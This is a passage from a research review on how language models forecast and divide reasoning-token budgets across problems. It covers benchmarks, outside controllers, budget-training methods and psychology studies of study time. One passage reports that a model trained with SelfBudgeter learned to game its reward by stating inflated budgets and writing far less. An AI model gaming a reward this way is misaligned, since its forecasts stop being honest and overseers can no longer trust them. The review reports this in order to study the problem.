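Al Nazi and Roy Dipta use the same random baseline for both scores, and it isn't held to any allocations. The enforced efficiency of −0.60 therefore compares plans that can lose points through underfunding with random orderings that can't, so it doesn't show that the models allocated tokens worse than chance. If the baseline also had to work within random allocations, it would score lower, and the models would look better by comparison. The comparison with an equal split avoids this problem because both sets of allocations are binding, and the models still score lower.

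The planning prompt may also encourage underfunding. The model must give "your estimate of output tokens required to solve this problem correctly" for each problem, but the estimates should not add up to more than the budget. A model that estimates 2,000 tokens for each of ten problems and has 10,000 in total should list only five. It might instead list all ten at 1,000 tokens each, half its actual estimate, to stay within the budget. The prompt doesn't explain that one of the scores depends on keeping to these numbers.

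The full-budget results show that this explanation is incomplete. At full budget, accurate estimates for all the problems add up exactly to the total, so the model has no need to shrink them, yet enforced regret was still 0.82. A model that overestimated what every problem needs might still shrink its estimates to fit, but its average allocation would then be about right, so the losses would have to come from dividing the total badly among the problems.

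Rewording the task made little difference. The researchers tested two models in both modes with a neutral prompt, one that described an autonomous agent, and one that described a timed exam. At half budget, enforced efficiency changed by at most 0.07. All three prompts kept the instruction about the total, so this test can't show how much that instruction matters.

The budget doesn't cover the tokens used to write the plan. With extended reasoning, GLM 5.1 could use up to 100,000 tokens on a plan, enough to work through some of the problems before deciding which to list. Solving problems in advance may therefore partly explain its high advisory scores and the better recognition of unanswerable questions in extended mode.

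### Revising the plan after each problem

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta ran a small test of whether models can correct a bad plan partway through a set of problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each worked through two AIME pools at full budget. After every problem, the model was told whether its answer was right and how many tokens remained, and it could revise the rest of its plan.

Kimi and GLM earned more points than their original plans had, while Gemini's average fell from 7.5 to 6. In three of the six pools, the new attempts beat the oracle, which uses only the old results. So the models benefited at least partly from the new attempts as well as from feedback, but six pools are too few to separate the two effects.

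Replanning also used between 1.1 and 4.7 times as many tokens as solving the problems, counting the text that the models had to reread. Kimi's replanning output alone was about twice the entire solving budget. The researchers didn't count any of these tokens against the budget. They also told the models which answers were correct, which an agent in real use often can't find out.

### Working under a live budget

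Other researchers have let models spend a shared budget as they work, instead of scoring an allocation by whether an earlier attempt would have fitted within it. Fan and colleagues set mathematics exams in which a model reads all the questions at once and works on them in a single stretch of reasoning. It can skip questions, do them in any order or return to them.

The models mostly took up questions in the order the prompt listed them, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two orders. Later questions tended to receive fewer tokens, and this tendency strengthened as exams grew from five questions to twenty with the same budget. The correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received went from −0.17 to −0.48. Five open-weight models did substantial work on 80 percent of the questions in the short exams but only 40 percent in the long ones.

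Models that work in order can miss the questions that offer the most points per token. Fan and colleagues measured each question's points per token using a separate attempt with up to 40,960 tokens. In ten-question exams with random point values, sorted from easy to hard, the questions that models worked on overlapped by 76 percent with the earliest questions and by 59 percent with the best-value questions, the same as chance would predict for the latter. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even in the separate attempt.

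The clearest evidence comes from exams in which the easiest questions carried the most points. On a 100-point scale, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest questions came first than when the easiest did. The questions, their values and the budget were the same, so a model that planned from its own estimates should have scored about the same in both orders. But the five open-weight models mostly lost few points, and some departed further from the printed order when the hardest questions came first.

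Telling the open-weight models to plan their token use raised the share of questions they reached in twenty-question exams from 40 to 54 percent. The instruction made them spread tokens more evenly, but they did not allocate them better. The already weak correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with giving each question an equal share in a separate session. With the shared budget, the models scored 2.6 points higher on exams of five questions, 0.4 points lower on exams of ten and 5 points lower on exams of twenty, where all seven models did worse. Some of that loss may come from handling twenty questions in one prompt. An equal split is also far from the best use of a budget. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* that an outside allocator was up to three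 times as accurate as an equal split when tokens were scarce.

### Contests with newer models

*R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models live, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It has 50 contests of six problems in each of three areas: mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. The budget was 20 or 80 percent of what the same model used on a contest without a limit. The model either worked alone with a token budget or acted as an agent with a limited number of computing actions, such as running a program.

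For comparison, the researchers had each model attempt every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. Their oracle uses the observed success rates to choose a level for each problem, or to skip it, within the contest's total budget. In many of these separate attempts, the model knew it had a tight limit, so the comparison accounts for a model writing less when told of one.

The oracle did better than the contest in 71 of 72 combinations of six models, two settings, two budgets and three areas, and tied in the other. Without tools, its average lead was 1.16 problems out of six. To check whether a long prompt alone could explain the gap, Wang and colleagues showed models all six problems but asked them to solve only one. Success fell by an average of only 1.1 percentage points.

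Luck inflates this oracle's lead too, because the oracle picks the best of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time at either of two budget levels. With five runs at each level, the higher of the two observed rates averages 62 percent. If all six problems were like this and the budget allowed either level, the oracle would appear to gain 0.74 points that no allocation could deliver. On many real problems, a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so the bias is smaller than this, but it could account for many of the narrow gaps, though not the widest ones. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.38 programming problems per contest on the tighter budget, and its oracle solved 3.12.

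Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, even though the researchers had randomised the order. On the tighter budget, models used between 21 and 53 percent of their tokens on the first problem, compared with 17 percent for an even split.

Annotators read the agents' records to find out why the agents missed problems that the oracle had selected. Under the tighter budget, four of the six models missed them most often because they had spent the budget on other problems. Under the looser budget, four models most often started a problem but gave up too soon. Only one annotator read each record, so agreement between annotators is unknown.

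The results for the two best-known models are hard to generalise. Wang and colleagues turned off reasoning in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because the providers don't reveal the models' reasoning text, and the resulting budgets were tiny. GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract reasoning problems at the tighter setting. In the agent setting, Claude had one computing action for six mathematics problems and solved 4.46 of them, as many as the oracle. The action limit doesn't restrict what a model works out in its own text, so this setting tests tool use more than the use of computation.

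Programming contests with a limited budget lead to a similar conclusion about older models. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fixed number of credits to spend on tokens, hints and local tests across 12 problems. GPT-5-Codex scored as high as 29 out of 54 in isolated runs, but its average was much lower, and it came second to Gemini 2.5 Pro in all four contests. Gemini attempted many problems and accepted more failures, while GPT-5-Codex attempted only those it was confident about. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low average entirely to how GPT-5-Codex handled budget and risk. One very good run doesn't establish that, since the model may also have been lucky with the problems it solved.

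None of these experiments shows how the leading models of late 2026 would plan with their reasoning turned on. TRIAGE tested smaller or older models from the major American developers, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. Wang and colleagues argue that general ability doesn't predict how well a model uses a shared budget, but they had capability scores for only five models. The correlation between ability and the gap to the oracle was negative in seven of twelve comparisons and averaged −0.29, so stronger models may well waste less. Training for this skill could also help. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to decide which problems to solve and which to skip under a shared token limit.

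## Adding the missing link by training or outside software

Models splitting a budget among several problems seem to waste many tokens that better planning would save. Developers have tried to fix this by having software or a second model control token use, and by training the model to plan for itself. Any of these methods can improve results, but a model manages its own computation only to the extent that it meets the four conditions without outside help.

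### Software that acts on the model's confidence

Cao and colleagues, who found that most of their nine models could partly predict their success but did not reliably adjust their reasoning to match, built a harness that makes the adjustment for the model:

1. The model rates its confidence before and after solving a problem, as in the earlier experiment, and gives a reason for the second rating.
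2. A small classifier converts the two ratings into a probability that the answer is right, and the software accepts the answer if that probability is high enough.
3. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four times in all. It sees its earlier answers and doubts but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake.
4. If there are several attempts, a separate judge picks one. The judge sees the reasoning and answers but not the confidence ratings.

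The researchers fitted the classifier to 100 problems with known ratings and results. They tested the complete harness only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one model whose ratings passed all their checks. The table compares the harness with other ways of using extra computation on 1,859 academic, programming and visual questions.

| Method | Correct (%) | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
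| Single attempt | 48.3 | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4 | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Software adds "Wait" to prolong the reasoning | 51.5 | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Harness | 56.9 | 2.4 | $0.78 |
| Four attempts, a reward model picks one | 49.8 | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, a language model picks one | 53.7 | 4.0 | $1.42 |

The harness beat both four-attempt methods at just over half their cost. Self-criticism was better value for a small budget, since it gained about 4 points for an extra 16 cents, while the harness gained 8.6 points for an extra 49 cents.

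These results don't show how much the confidence ratings helped, because the harness also adds feedback, more attempts and a judge. In a smaller test on 100 questions, a single attempt got 44 right and the full harness got 47. A version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7. Random retries accounted for more than half of the gain, and the remaining difference of about one question could easily be chance.

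There is better evidence that the ratings identified answers worth keeping. When the harness accepted a first answer, that answer was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent when stopping was random. With retries, accuracy rose from 16 to 42 percent on the problems where the model was least confident after its first attempt, and fell slightly, from 67 to 64 percent, on those where it was most confident.

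The model itself meets only part of the first condition, because it predicts whether it will succeed but not how much computation it will need. The rating it gives after an attempt may matter more than the one it gives before. On the 100 questions, removing the later rating lowered the score by 5 points and removing the earlier one lowered it by 2, but the test is too small for either difference to be reliable. Only the harness meets the third condition, since it makes the amount of computation depend on the model's confidence. The fourth condition is untested because the problems don't share a budget. The harness gives low-confidence problems nearly the maximum number of attempts, which would be wasteful if the same tokens could solve an easier problem.

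### A second model that supervises the reasoning

The harness can act only after a complete attempt. *MetaCtrl* intervenes while the model is still reasoning, using a separate controller with 4 billion parameters and leaving the reasoning model's weights unchanged. The reasoning model pauses at the ends of paragraphs. The controller then either lets it continue or adds a sentence to the text before it resumes, prompting it to give only the essential steps, move directly to the answer, or conclude.

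Formally, the controller follows a policy *π*(*a_t* | *s_t*). The state *s_t* contains the problem, the reasoning so far and any earlier interventions, and *a_t* is the chosen action. The controller learns by reinforcement learning from the outcomes of eight supervised attempts at each problem. The reward for an attempt of *L* tokens is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+0.5\,\dfrac{L_{\max}-L}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}} & \text{if the answer is correct}\\[2mm] -1 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

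where *L*_max and *L*_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at that problem. If the correct attempts used 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Each attempt competes only with others at the same problem, so the controller loses nothing on a hard problem just because every correct answer to it is long.

The reward also determines how much risk of a mistake the controller should accept to save tokens. Suppose a long attempt is certain to succeed and earns 1, while a short one earns 1.5 if correct and −1 if wrong. If the short one succeeds with probability *p*, it earns 1.5*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so the controller gains by cutting the reasoning short when *p* is above 0.8. The researchers tried five sets of reward values, and the same calculation gives a break-even probability for each.

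| Reward if correct / if wrong / maximum bonus | Break-even probability | MATH-500: correct (%) | MATH-500: tokens | AIME 2024: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 1 | 0.67 | 82.0 | 1,284 | 30.7 |
| 1 / −0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 | 85.8 | 1,553 | 40.7 |
| 1 / −1 / 0.5 (main version) | 0.80 | 88.0 | 1,644 | 56.7 |
| 1.5 / −1 / 0.5 | 0.83 | 88.8 | 1,739 | 40.7 |
| 2 / −1 / 0.5 | 0.86 | 90.8 | 1,921 | 44.0 |
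| No controller | – | 85.2 | 2,857 | 50.0 |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy and length both rise with the break-even probability, as the calculation predicts. This pattern does not hold on AIME 2024, where the main version does better than the uncontrolled model but the other four do worse. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the main version's gain may be luck.

On four sets of mathematics and science problems, the main version raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 53.3 to 59.0 percent and cut its tokens by 47.3 percent. The researchers trained the controller with this model alone, but it also worked with others. Qwen3-14B improved from 71.0 to 74.1 percent with 53.7 percent fewer tokens, while a 32-billion-parameter model kept about the same accuracy with 45.6 percent fewer. Even with the controller running on the same chip, Qwen3-8B took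 an average of 22 seconds per science question, down from 81. The researchers took many of their baseline results from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

Much larger models that had not been trained as controllers did worse than the small trained one. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the controller lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 58.0 to 55.2 percent, while the small trained controller raised it to 62.8 percent.

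In this arrangement, the controller does the monitoring and makes the decisions. The reasoning model makes no forecast, and it contributes to the second condition only by writing less when instructed to, without a set limit. Since the controller works with models it wasn't trained on, it can't depend much on knowledge specific to one of them. It probably responds to signs that any reader could learn to spot in the text, such as repeated checks of a finished answer. Using these signs can save many tokens, but it is poor evidence that the reasoning model can assess itself.

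### Training a model to state a budget and keep to it

A model could instead set its own limit. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a token budget to TALE, a 2024 method by Han, Wang and colleagues. TALE estimates a suitable number of tokens for a question, then includes that number in the prompt for the answer. This works only if the model keeps to that number without having been trained to. In *MetaCtrl*'s comparison, TALE cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 26 percent on average but by only 2 percent on AIME, and average accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.0 percent.

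Li and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to write an estimated token budget before each solution and then keep the solution to about that length. They began by fine-tuning the models on 3,630 correct solutions, each with its actual length filled in as the budget.

Reinforcement learning came next. If the original model had solved a problem, the new model lost 0.4 points for stating a budget larger than the original answer. Another part of the reward depended on how well the answer kept to the stated budget. For a correct answer of *ℓ* tokens with a budget of *b*, it was

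$$0.5+0.25\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,\lvert \ell-(1-\alpha)b\rvert}{2\alpha b}\right)$$

if *ℓ* was within a tolerance of *αb* from the budget, and 0.5 otherwise. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and *α* = 0.1, a correct answer earns 1 at 900 tokens, 0.75 at 1,000 and 0.5 at 1,100. Wrong answers earn between −0.5 and 0.

This formula gives the highest reward to an answer that is shorter than its budget by the full tolerance. When the researchers fixed *α* at 0.5, the model learned late in training to state inflated budgets and write much less than they allowed, so the budget no longer forecast the answer's length accurately. They solved this by lowering *α* steadily from 6 to 0.1 during training.

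The table gives the percentage correct and the average number of tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1 / 2,865 | 74.9 / 5,327 | 22.2 / 14,444 |
| Rewarded only for format and correct answers | 84.6 / 1,258 | 76.3 / 3,123 | 20.0 / 11,095 |
| Rewarded for budgets as well | 84.1 / 1,232 | 78.5 / 2,327 | 21.1 / 4,288 |

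On the easy problems of GSM8K, the model's answers became shorter and more accurate even without the budget rewards, and adding the rewards brought almost no further improvement. The rewards mattered much more on AIME, where they cut the length by more than half. Much of the saving also had little to do with planning. The researchers examined GSM8K problems that the model solved both before and after training and whose answers became at least 30 percent shorter. In 96 percent of them, the saving came from dropping conversational filler such as "Hmm, okay".

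Li and colleagues also report how closely other versions of the model kept to their budgets. For a version that started from GSM8K examples, about 98 percent of GSM8K answers and 96 percent of answers to the harder MATH problems came within 50 percent of the stated budget. This standard is loose, because an answer with a budget of 1,000 tokens can run to 1,500. A version that started from harder examples solved more problems but met the same standard only 71 to 78 percent of the time.

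Close agreement between budget and length can come from good prediction or good control. A model that exactly predicts the natural length of its answer will match its own budget without adjusting anything. When the researchers set the budget themselves, larger budgets did produce longer answers, but the length didn't increase by as many tokens as the budget did. The model therefore has some control over its length, and some of the agreement with its own budgets probably comes from prediction.

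This model comes closer to managing its own computation than one under an outside controller, because it predicts how many tokens it will use and then roughly keeps to the prediction. But it doesn't predict whether it will succeed, it attempts every problem, and it works on one problem at a time. The method therefore can't show whether a model would give up on one problem to save tokens for another.

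### Training a model to divide a budget

*ROI-Reasoning* trains a model to make that choice. The model sees several problems at once and must answer them in a fixed order within a shared limit of *B* tokens. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\le B$$

where *π* is the model's policy, *r_i* is the reward for problem *i* and *c_i* is the number of tokens it uses. The researchers call this an ordered stochastic multiple-choice knapsack problem. The model chooses one level of effort for each problem, including none at all, without knowing the cost or the result in advance. It also can't return to an earlier problem, so every token it uses on the first is gone when it reaches the last.

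The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small and doesn't produce long reasoning by default. In the first stage of training, it learned to write a level for the expected length before each solution: level 0 for under 256 tokens, level 1 for 256 to 512, and level 2 for more. Level 3 means the problem is too hard, so the model writes "NA" and moves on. The researchers based the correct levels on the lengths of the model's own successful solutions, and assigned level 3 to problems it failed in every sample.

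In the second stage, the model practised on sets of three problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and software cut it off when it reached the limit. Reinforcement learning rewarded

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct and its predicted level matches its actual length}\big]$$

Skipping a problem earns nothing by itself, so it pays only if the saved tokens help to solve a later one.

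For the main test, the researchers built 5,000 sets of three problems, one each from GSM8K, MATH and AIME. They presented every set in a mixed order and again with harder problems first, with limits of 1,024 and 512 tokens. The table gives the average number of problems solved per set.

| | Mixed order, 1,024 | Mixed order, 512 | Hard first, 1,024 | Hard first, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
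| First stage only | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Both stages | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Both stages, without cost levels | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning only, without cost levels | 1.18 | 0.72 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no special training | 1.41 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.32 |

The trained model solved six times as many problems as the original model in the hardest condition. GPT-4o-mini, an older but stronger model, did better than the trained model with 1,024 tokens but much worse with 512.

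Comparing the versions with and without cost levels shows whether explicit forecasts help. At 1,024 tokens, the limit used in training, the model did slightly better without them, so practice alone was enough for it to learn to use that budget well. At 512 tokens, a limit it had never practised, the version with cost levels solved 0.17 to 0.25 more problems. This is the study's best evidence that forecasts help a model adapt to a new budget, although the levels might also have made its answers shorter in general.

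Much of the improvement came from something other than dividing tokens well. The researchers also tested a limit of 4,096 tokens, where the original model no longer gained from a larger budget and allocation should hardly matter. At that limit, the original model solved 22.6 percent of the problems on the mixed order, and the trained model solved 38.0 percent. Training must have made the model better at solving the problems, or at handling three of them in one prompt. The table compares this gain with those at smaller limits, in percentage points.

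| Gain from training | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed order | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Hard first | 16 | 21 | 26 |

If the gain at 4,096 tokens measures better problem solving, better use of the budget accounts for at most about 10 of the 26 points gained in the hardest condition. That share may come from shorter solutions as well as better choices about what to skip. In one example, the model solved the first two problems in 183 tokens, compared with 297 after the first stage of training alone, and so had enough left for the third.

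This method comes closest to having the model meet the four conditions by itself. The model predicts the length of its answers, decides whether to skip a problem and writes the answers, while software only enforces the total limit. The predicted levels matched the actual ones 87 to 92 percent of the time. But each level covers a wide range of lengths, and a model that always wrote short answers could match them by always predicting level 0. The researchers also didn't change a predicted level to see whether the answer's length would change too, so the wording of the problem could determine both.

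### Latent or newly taught

These successes may mean that the models already had the ability and needed only a way to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received no training in the harness, and 100 problems were enough to fit a classifier that could use its ratings. Li and colleagues' model also needed little training to forecast its computation use. After one pass through a fine-tuning set based on GSM8K, and before any reinforcement learning, 86 percent of its GSM8K answers were within 50 percent of the stated budget.

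*ROI-Reasoning* seems to support this reading even more strongly. The researchers adapted TALE by having the untrained model rate how much computation each of three multiple-choice questions would need, then giving it those ratings when it answered. When the hard questions came first and the model had only 256 tokens, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.93 out of 3.

The last two results both have simpler explanations. Answers to GSM8K problems tend to be short, so their length is fairly easy to guess, and the same fine-tuned model was within 50 percent of its budget on only 41 percent of MATH problems. Reinforcement learning raised that to 96 percent, but it also cut the average answer from 3,043 tokens to 780, which may have made the lengths easier to predict. On the multiple-choice questions, random guessing would earn about 0.6 points. The original model scored 0.06, probably because it usually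 ran out of tokens before answering. If so, anything that shortened its answers would have helped. The same prompting helped little in mathematics, where the score rose from 0.15 to 0.18 in the hardest condition and fell from 0.60 to 0.43 in the easiest.

The other interpretation is that training teaches something new. The controller in *MetaCtrl* started with a poor policy, asking for only the essential steps in 87 percent of its decisions on the hardest MATH-500 problems. After training, it let the reasoning continue in 77 percent of them. The poor results of much larger untrained controllers also suggest that general ability doesn't supply this skill. In *ROI-Reasoning*, the model learned which problems to skip from labels based on its own record, so it could have learned, without assessing itself at all, to skip problems that resemble AIME questions.

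A skill that transfers widely is less likely to be a habit fitted to the training problems. The training in *ROI-Reasoning* carried over to longer sets. Given five problems in mixed order and 1,024 tokens, the trained model solved 40.6 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for the original model. But the researchers retrained the model for multiple-choice questions and again for programming, so those results show that the method works in other subjects but don't show that the learned skill transfers to them. The estimates that Lin and colleagues trained in BAGEN carried over poorly between environments.

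Brevity learned in one subject seems to carry over to others better than planning does. On graduate-level science questions, Li and colleagues' mathematics-trained model used 3,327 tokens, compared with 11,781 for the original model, but its accuracy fell from 33.0 to 30.7 percent. The controller in *MetaCtrl*, also trained only on mathematics, shortened programming answers by 72 percent and raised accuracy from 38.4 to 42.3 percent. A model could get either result without predicting which problems need more tokens than others.

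Each reading probably fits a different ability. Some models can judge a finished answer without further training and lack only a rule for acting on that judgment. The ability to choose what to leave out under a shared limit seems to come mostly from training, at least in small models. The training experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. A leading model might need far less of this training, particularly if its developer has already trained it to vary the length of its output with an effort setting.

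## What evidence would show that monitoring and control combine

The training studies produced models that forecast their token use and solve more problems per token, but they didn't show that the forecasts determine how the models use their tokens. There is no agreed way to test this, and Liu and colleagues found no consensus on how to define or measure metacognition in language models. Under one definition they report, by Fleig-Goldstein, a model has to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the constraints change, in cases where it would otherwise do worse. This comes close to what a budget requires. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people for decades, and some of their methods could work for models.

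### Study time in people

A student with limited study time has to divide it among items, much as a model divides its tokens among problems. *Metacognitive and control strategies in study-time allocation* (Son and Metcalfe, 2000) reviewed 19 published studies and found that people generally gave more time to the items they judged difficult. But the people in those studies typically had short materials and plenty of time. When Son and Metcalfe gave people too little time, they spent more of it on the items they judged easy, especially if they expected a test. In another experiment, people under high time pressure preferred to study the sonnets they judged easy, while people under moderate pressure had no preference.

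This reversal suggests that people considered both their judgments and the time available, because a habit of working longer on whatever seems hard would not reverse. But it doesn't prove that the judgments caused the choices. Difficulty could lower a person's confidence and separately affect how long they study, for example because a harder poem takes longer to read.

Metcalfe and Finn (2008), in *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice*, changed people's judgments without changing what they had learned. People studied word pairs in two rounds. They saw some pairs once in the first round and three times in the second, and other pairs three times and then once. By the end they recalled both kinds about equally well, but they were more confident about the pairs they had seen three times in the first round, and they more often chose to restudy the others.

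Because recall was equal, a difference in learning can't explain the difference in choices. But the conclusion assumes that the study schedule affected choices only through the judgments. People might instead have picked certain pairs because they remembered seeing them only once at first. This is less likely because people also chose to restudy more items when psychologists lowered their confidence in another way, by asking how likely they were to forget an item instead of how likely they were to remember it.

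Effort can also influence judgments. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006) found evidence of influence in both directions, sometimes in the same situation. People tend to feel more confident about an item when they put more effort into it to reach a goal, but less confident when the item itself demands the effort. A match between a model's forecasts and its token use therefore doesn't show which influenced the other. If a model allocates 5,000 tokens to a problem and then predicts that it will need 5,000, the two match perfectly even though the forecast didn't influence the allocation.

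Psychologists have also tested whether people's choices are good, which corresponds to the fourth condition. *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time* (Metcalfe and Kornell, 2003) found that people who could choose gave the most time to items of medium difficulty. When the researchers set the study times instead, people performed best if the medium items received the most time, so their own strategy had been largely appropriate. Researchers could test a model the same way by assigning it different allocations and comparing the results with those of its own plan.

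### Changing a model's forecast

None of the experiments described so far changed a model's forecasts of success or compute use and then let the model divide a budget. The test outlined below is a proposal based on the four conditions and the weaknesses of existing studies.

The simplest way to change a forecast is to edit its text. If a model writes that a problem will need 2,000 tokens, software can change the number to 4,000 before the model writes its plan. If the plan changes, that shows the model uses the written number, but it might use any number written there, even one that didn't come from its own assessment.

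Researchers could instead fine-tune a copy of the model to predict that one kind of problem will use more of the budget, without training it to plan or solve differently. This is the closest equivalent to Metcalfe and Finn's experiment. A third option is to steer the model's activations, which leaves the text unchanged but may alter more than the prediction. Each method has a different weakness, so similar results from all three would be much stronger evidence than a result from one.

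The steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest so far to showing that monitoring and control combine, although it tested abstention rather than token use. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when the researchers lowered its confidence by the largest amount they tried, and on 7.0 percent when they raised it. They estimated that 67 percent of this effect came from the shift in confidence and 26 percent from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

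This split is less informative than it looks. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. But the model always chose the most probable option, so the gap determines the choice almost by definition. A budget test should measure the forecast separately from the choice by applying the same intervention in another session and asking only for the forecast.

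The researchers would also have to confirm that the intervention left the model's ability unchanged. They could run the altered model on each problem by itself and compare its success rate and token use with those of the original. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent as steering raised the model's confidence. Steering may have damaged the model's answers, or the model may only have been attempting harder questions. Repeating the steering without an option to abstain would distinguish these explanations.

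If ability is unchanged, a simple ratio measures how strongly the allocation depends on the forecast:

$$\beta=\frac{a_1-a_0}{\hat c_1-\hat c_0}$$

Here *ĉ*₀ and *ĉ*₁ are the predicted costs before and after the intervention, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the allocations. If the predicted cost rises from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and the allocation rises from 2,200 to 3,200, *β* is 0.5, so each extra predicted token adds half a token to the allocation. If the allocation does not depend on the predicted cost, *β* is 0.

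The right response to a higher forecast depends on the budget, as it did for Son and Metcalfe's students. If the forecast for a problem rises to 4,000 tokens and the budget is large, the model should allocate more tokens to that problem. If it has only 3,000 tokens for the whole set, it should skip the problem and use the tokens on others. A habit of writing more on problems that look hard could produce the increase but not the skipping. Researchers should therefore make the same change to the forecast under both budgets and check whether the response reverses.

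Asking for a forecast can also change what a model does next. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* (2026) reports that asking people to judge their learning led them to restudy more items, for all three kinds of material tested. *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that people's study times were less closely related to difficulty when they also made these judgments. In some runs, the model should therefore receive only the problems and the budget. If it plans well only when asked for forecasts, it depends on the prompt to connect monitoring with control.

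### Separating the sources of loss

A model that scores below the oracle may have predicted badly, planned badly or failed to keep to its plan. Researchers can tell these causes apart by scoring each stage. Suppose a model has a budget of 10,000 tokens and can solve four problems, which need 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. In the first three rows of the table, each allocation is a hard limit, and tokens left over from one problem can't go to another. In the live run, only the total is limited.

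| | Tokens for each problem, in thousands | Solved | Point lost to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | – |
| Model's estimates, used as allocations | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3 | Prediction |
| Plan the model submits | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2 | Planning |
| Live run | 8.5 on the first, 1.5 left | 1 | Adherence |

The model confuses the costs of the last two problems, so a plan based on its estimates would leave the fourth short. It then ignores its estimates and submits an equal split, which is enough only for the first two. In the live run it keeps checking its first answer until it has too few tokens left for any other problem. In general,

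$$V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{live}}=(V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{est}})+(V_{\text{est}}-V_{\text{plan}})+(V_{\text{plan}}-V_{\text{live}})$$

where each *V* is the number of problems solved at that stage. The three brackets are the losses to prediction, planning and adherence.

A developer can't tell from these losses how much each repair would raise the score. With perfect estimates, this model would still split the budget equally, exceed the first problem's share, and solve only one problem. Better planning alone wouldn't help, because the model doesn't follow its plan. Following its current plan, with no other change, would raise the score to 2. To measure each gain, researchers could run the model live with the amount of computation each problem really needs stated in its prompt, with a plan that software builds from the model's estimates, or with software enforcing the model's allocations.

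A loss can also be negative. If the model gave the estimates in the table but submitted allocations of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, its plan would beat the one based on its estimates by a point. A consistent gain of this kind over many sets of problems would suggest that the model used information missing from its stated estimates.

Because results on real problems vary between runs, the oracle needs success rates at several token limits, like those Wang, Ma and colleagues measured for R^3-Bench. Researchers could choose the oracle's allocations using half of the runs and score them on the other half, so that limits that did well by chance in the first half don't inflate its score.

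The budget in the example is also too large for a real test. It covers all four problems exactly, so a model that stopped whenever it had an answer would solve them all without a plan. A useful budget forces the model to skip some problems.

### Controls

A model could score well without using its forecasts, or make good forecasts without knowing anything about itself. Each control tests one such explanation.

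| Control | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| A predictor that uses only the length, topic and wording of the question | The forecasts reflect visible signs of difficulty |
| A second model trained to predict the first model's results | The forecasts reflect what any model could learn from the first one's record |
| An equal split of the whole budget | Using all the tokens is enough, however the model divides them |
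| The model's own allocations, shuffled among the problems | Unequal allocations help whichever problems receive them |
| Subjects and budgets absent from training | The model has memorised typical costs for familiar problems |

The equal split and the shuffle can give different results, so one can't replace the other. In the four-problem example, an equal split solves two problems. If researchers shuffle the oracle's allocations at random, the first problem always has enough tokens, the second has enough three quarters of the time, the third half the time and the fourth a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5 problems solved. Unequal allocations therefore gain half a problem on average without any matching of tokens to problems. Allocating tokens by the model's estimates solves three problems, one more than the equal split, but only half of that gain comes from matching.

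If the model beats the shuffle, its advantage might come from the act of planning rather than from the plan. For example, it may have solved some problems while deciding how to rank them. To separate such effects, psychologists use a yoked group, whose members follow the choices another learner made. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* explains that this comparison is useful only after learners who choose for themselves have outperformed a group with random choices. A similar test for a model gives its finished plan to a fresh copy. If the copy does equally well, the benefit comes from the plan.

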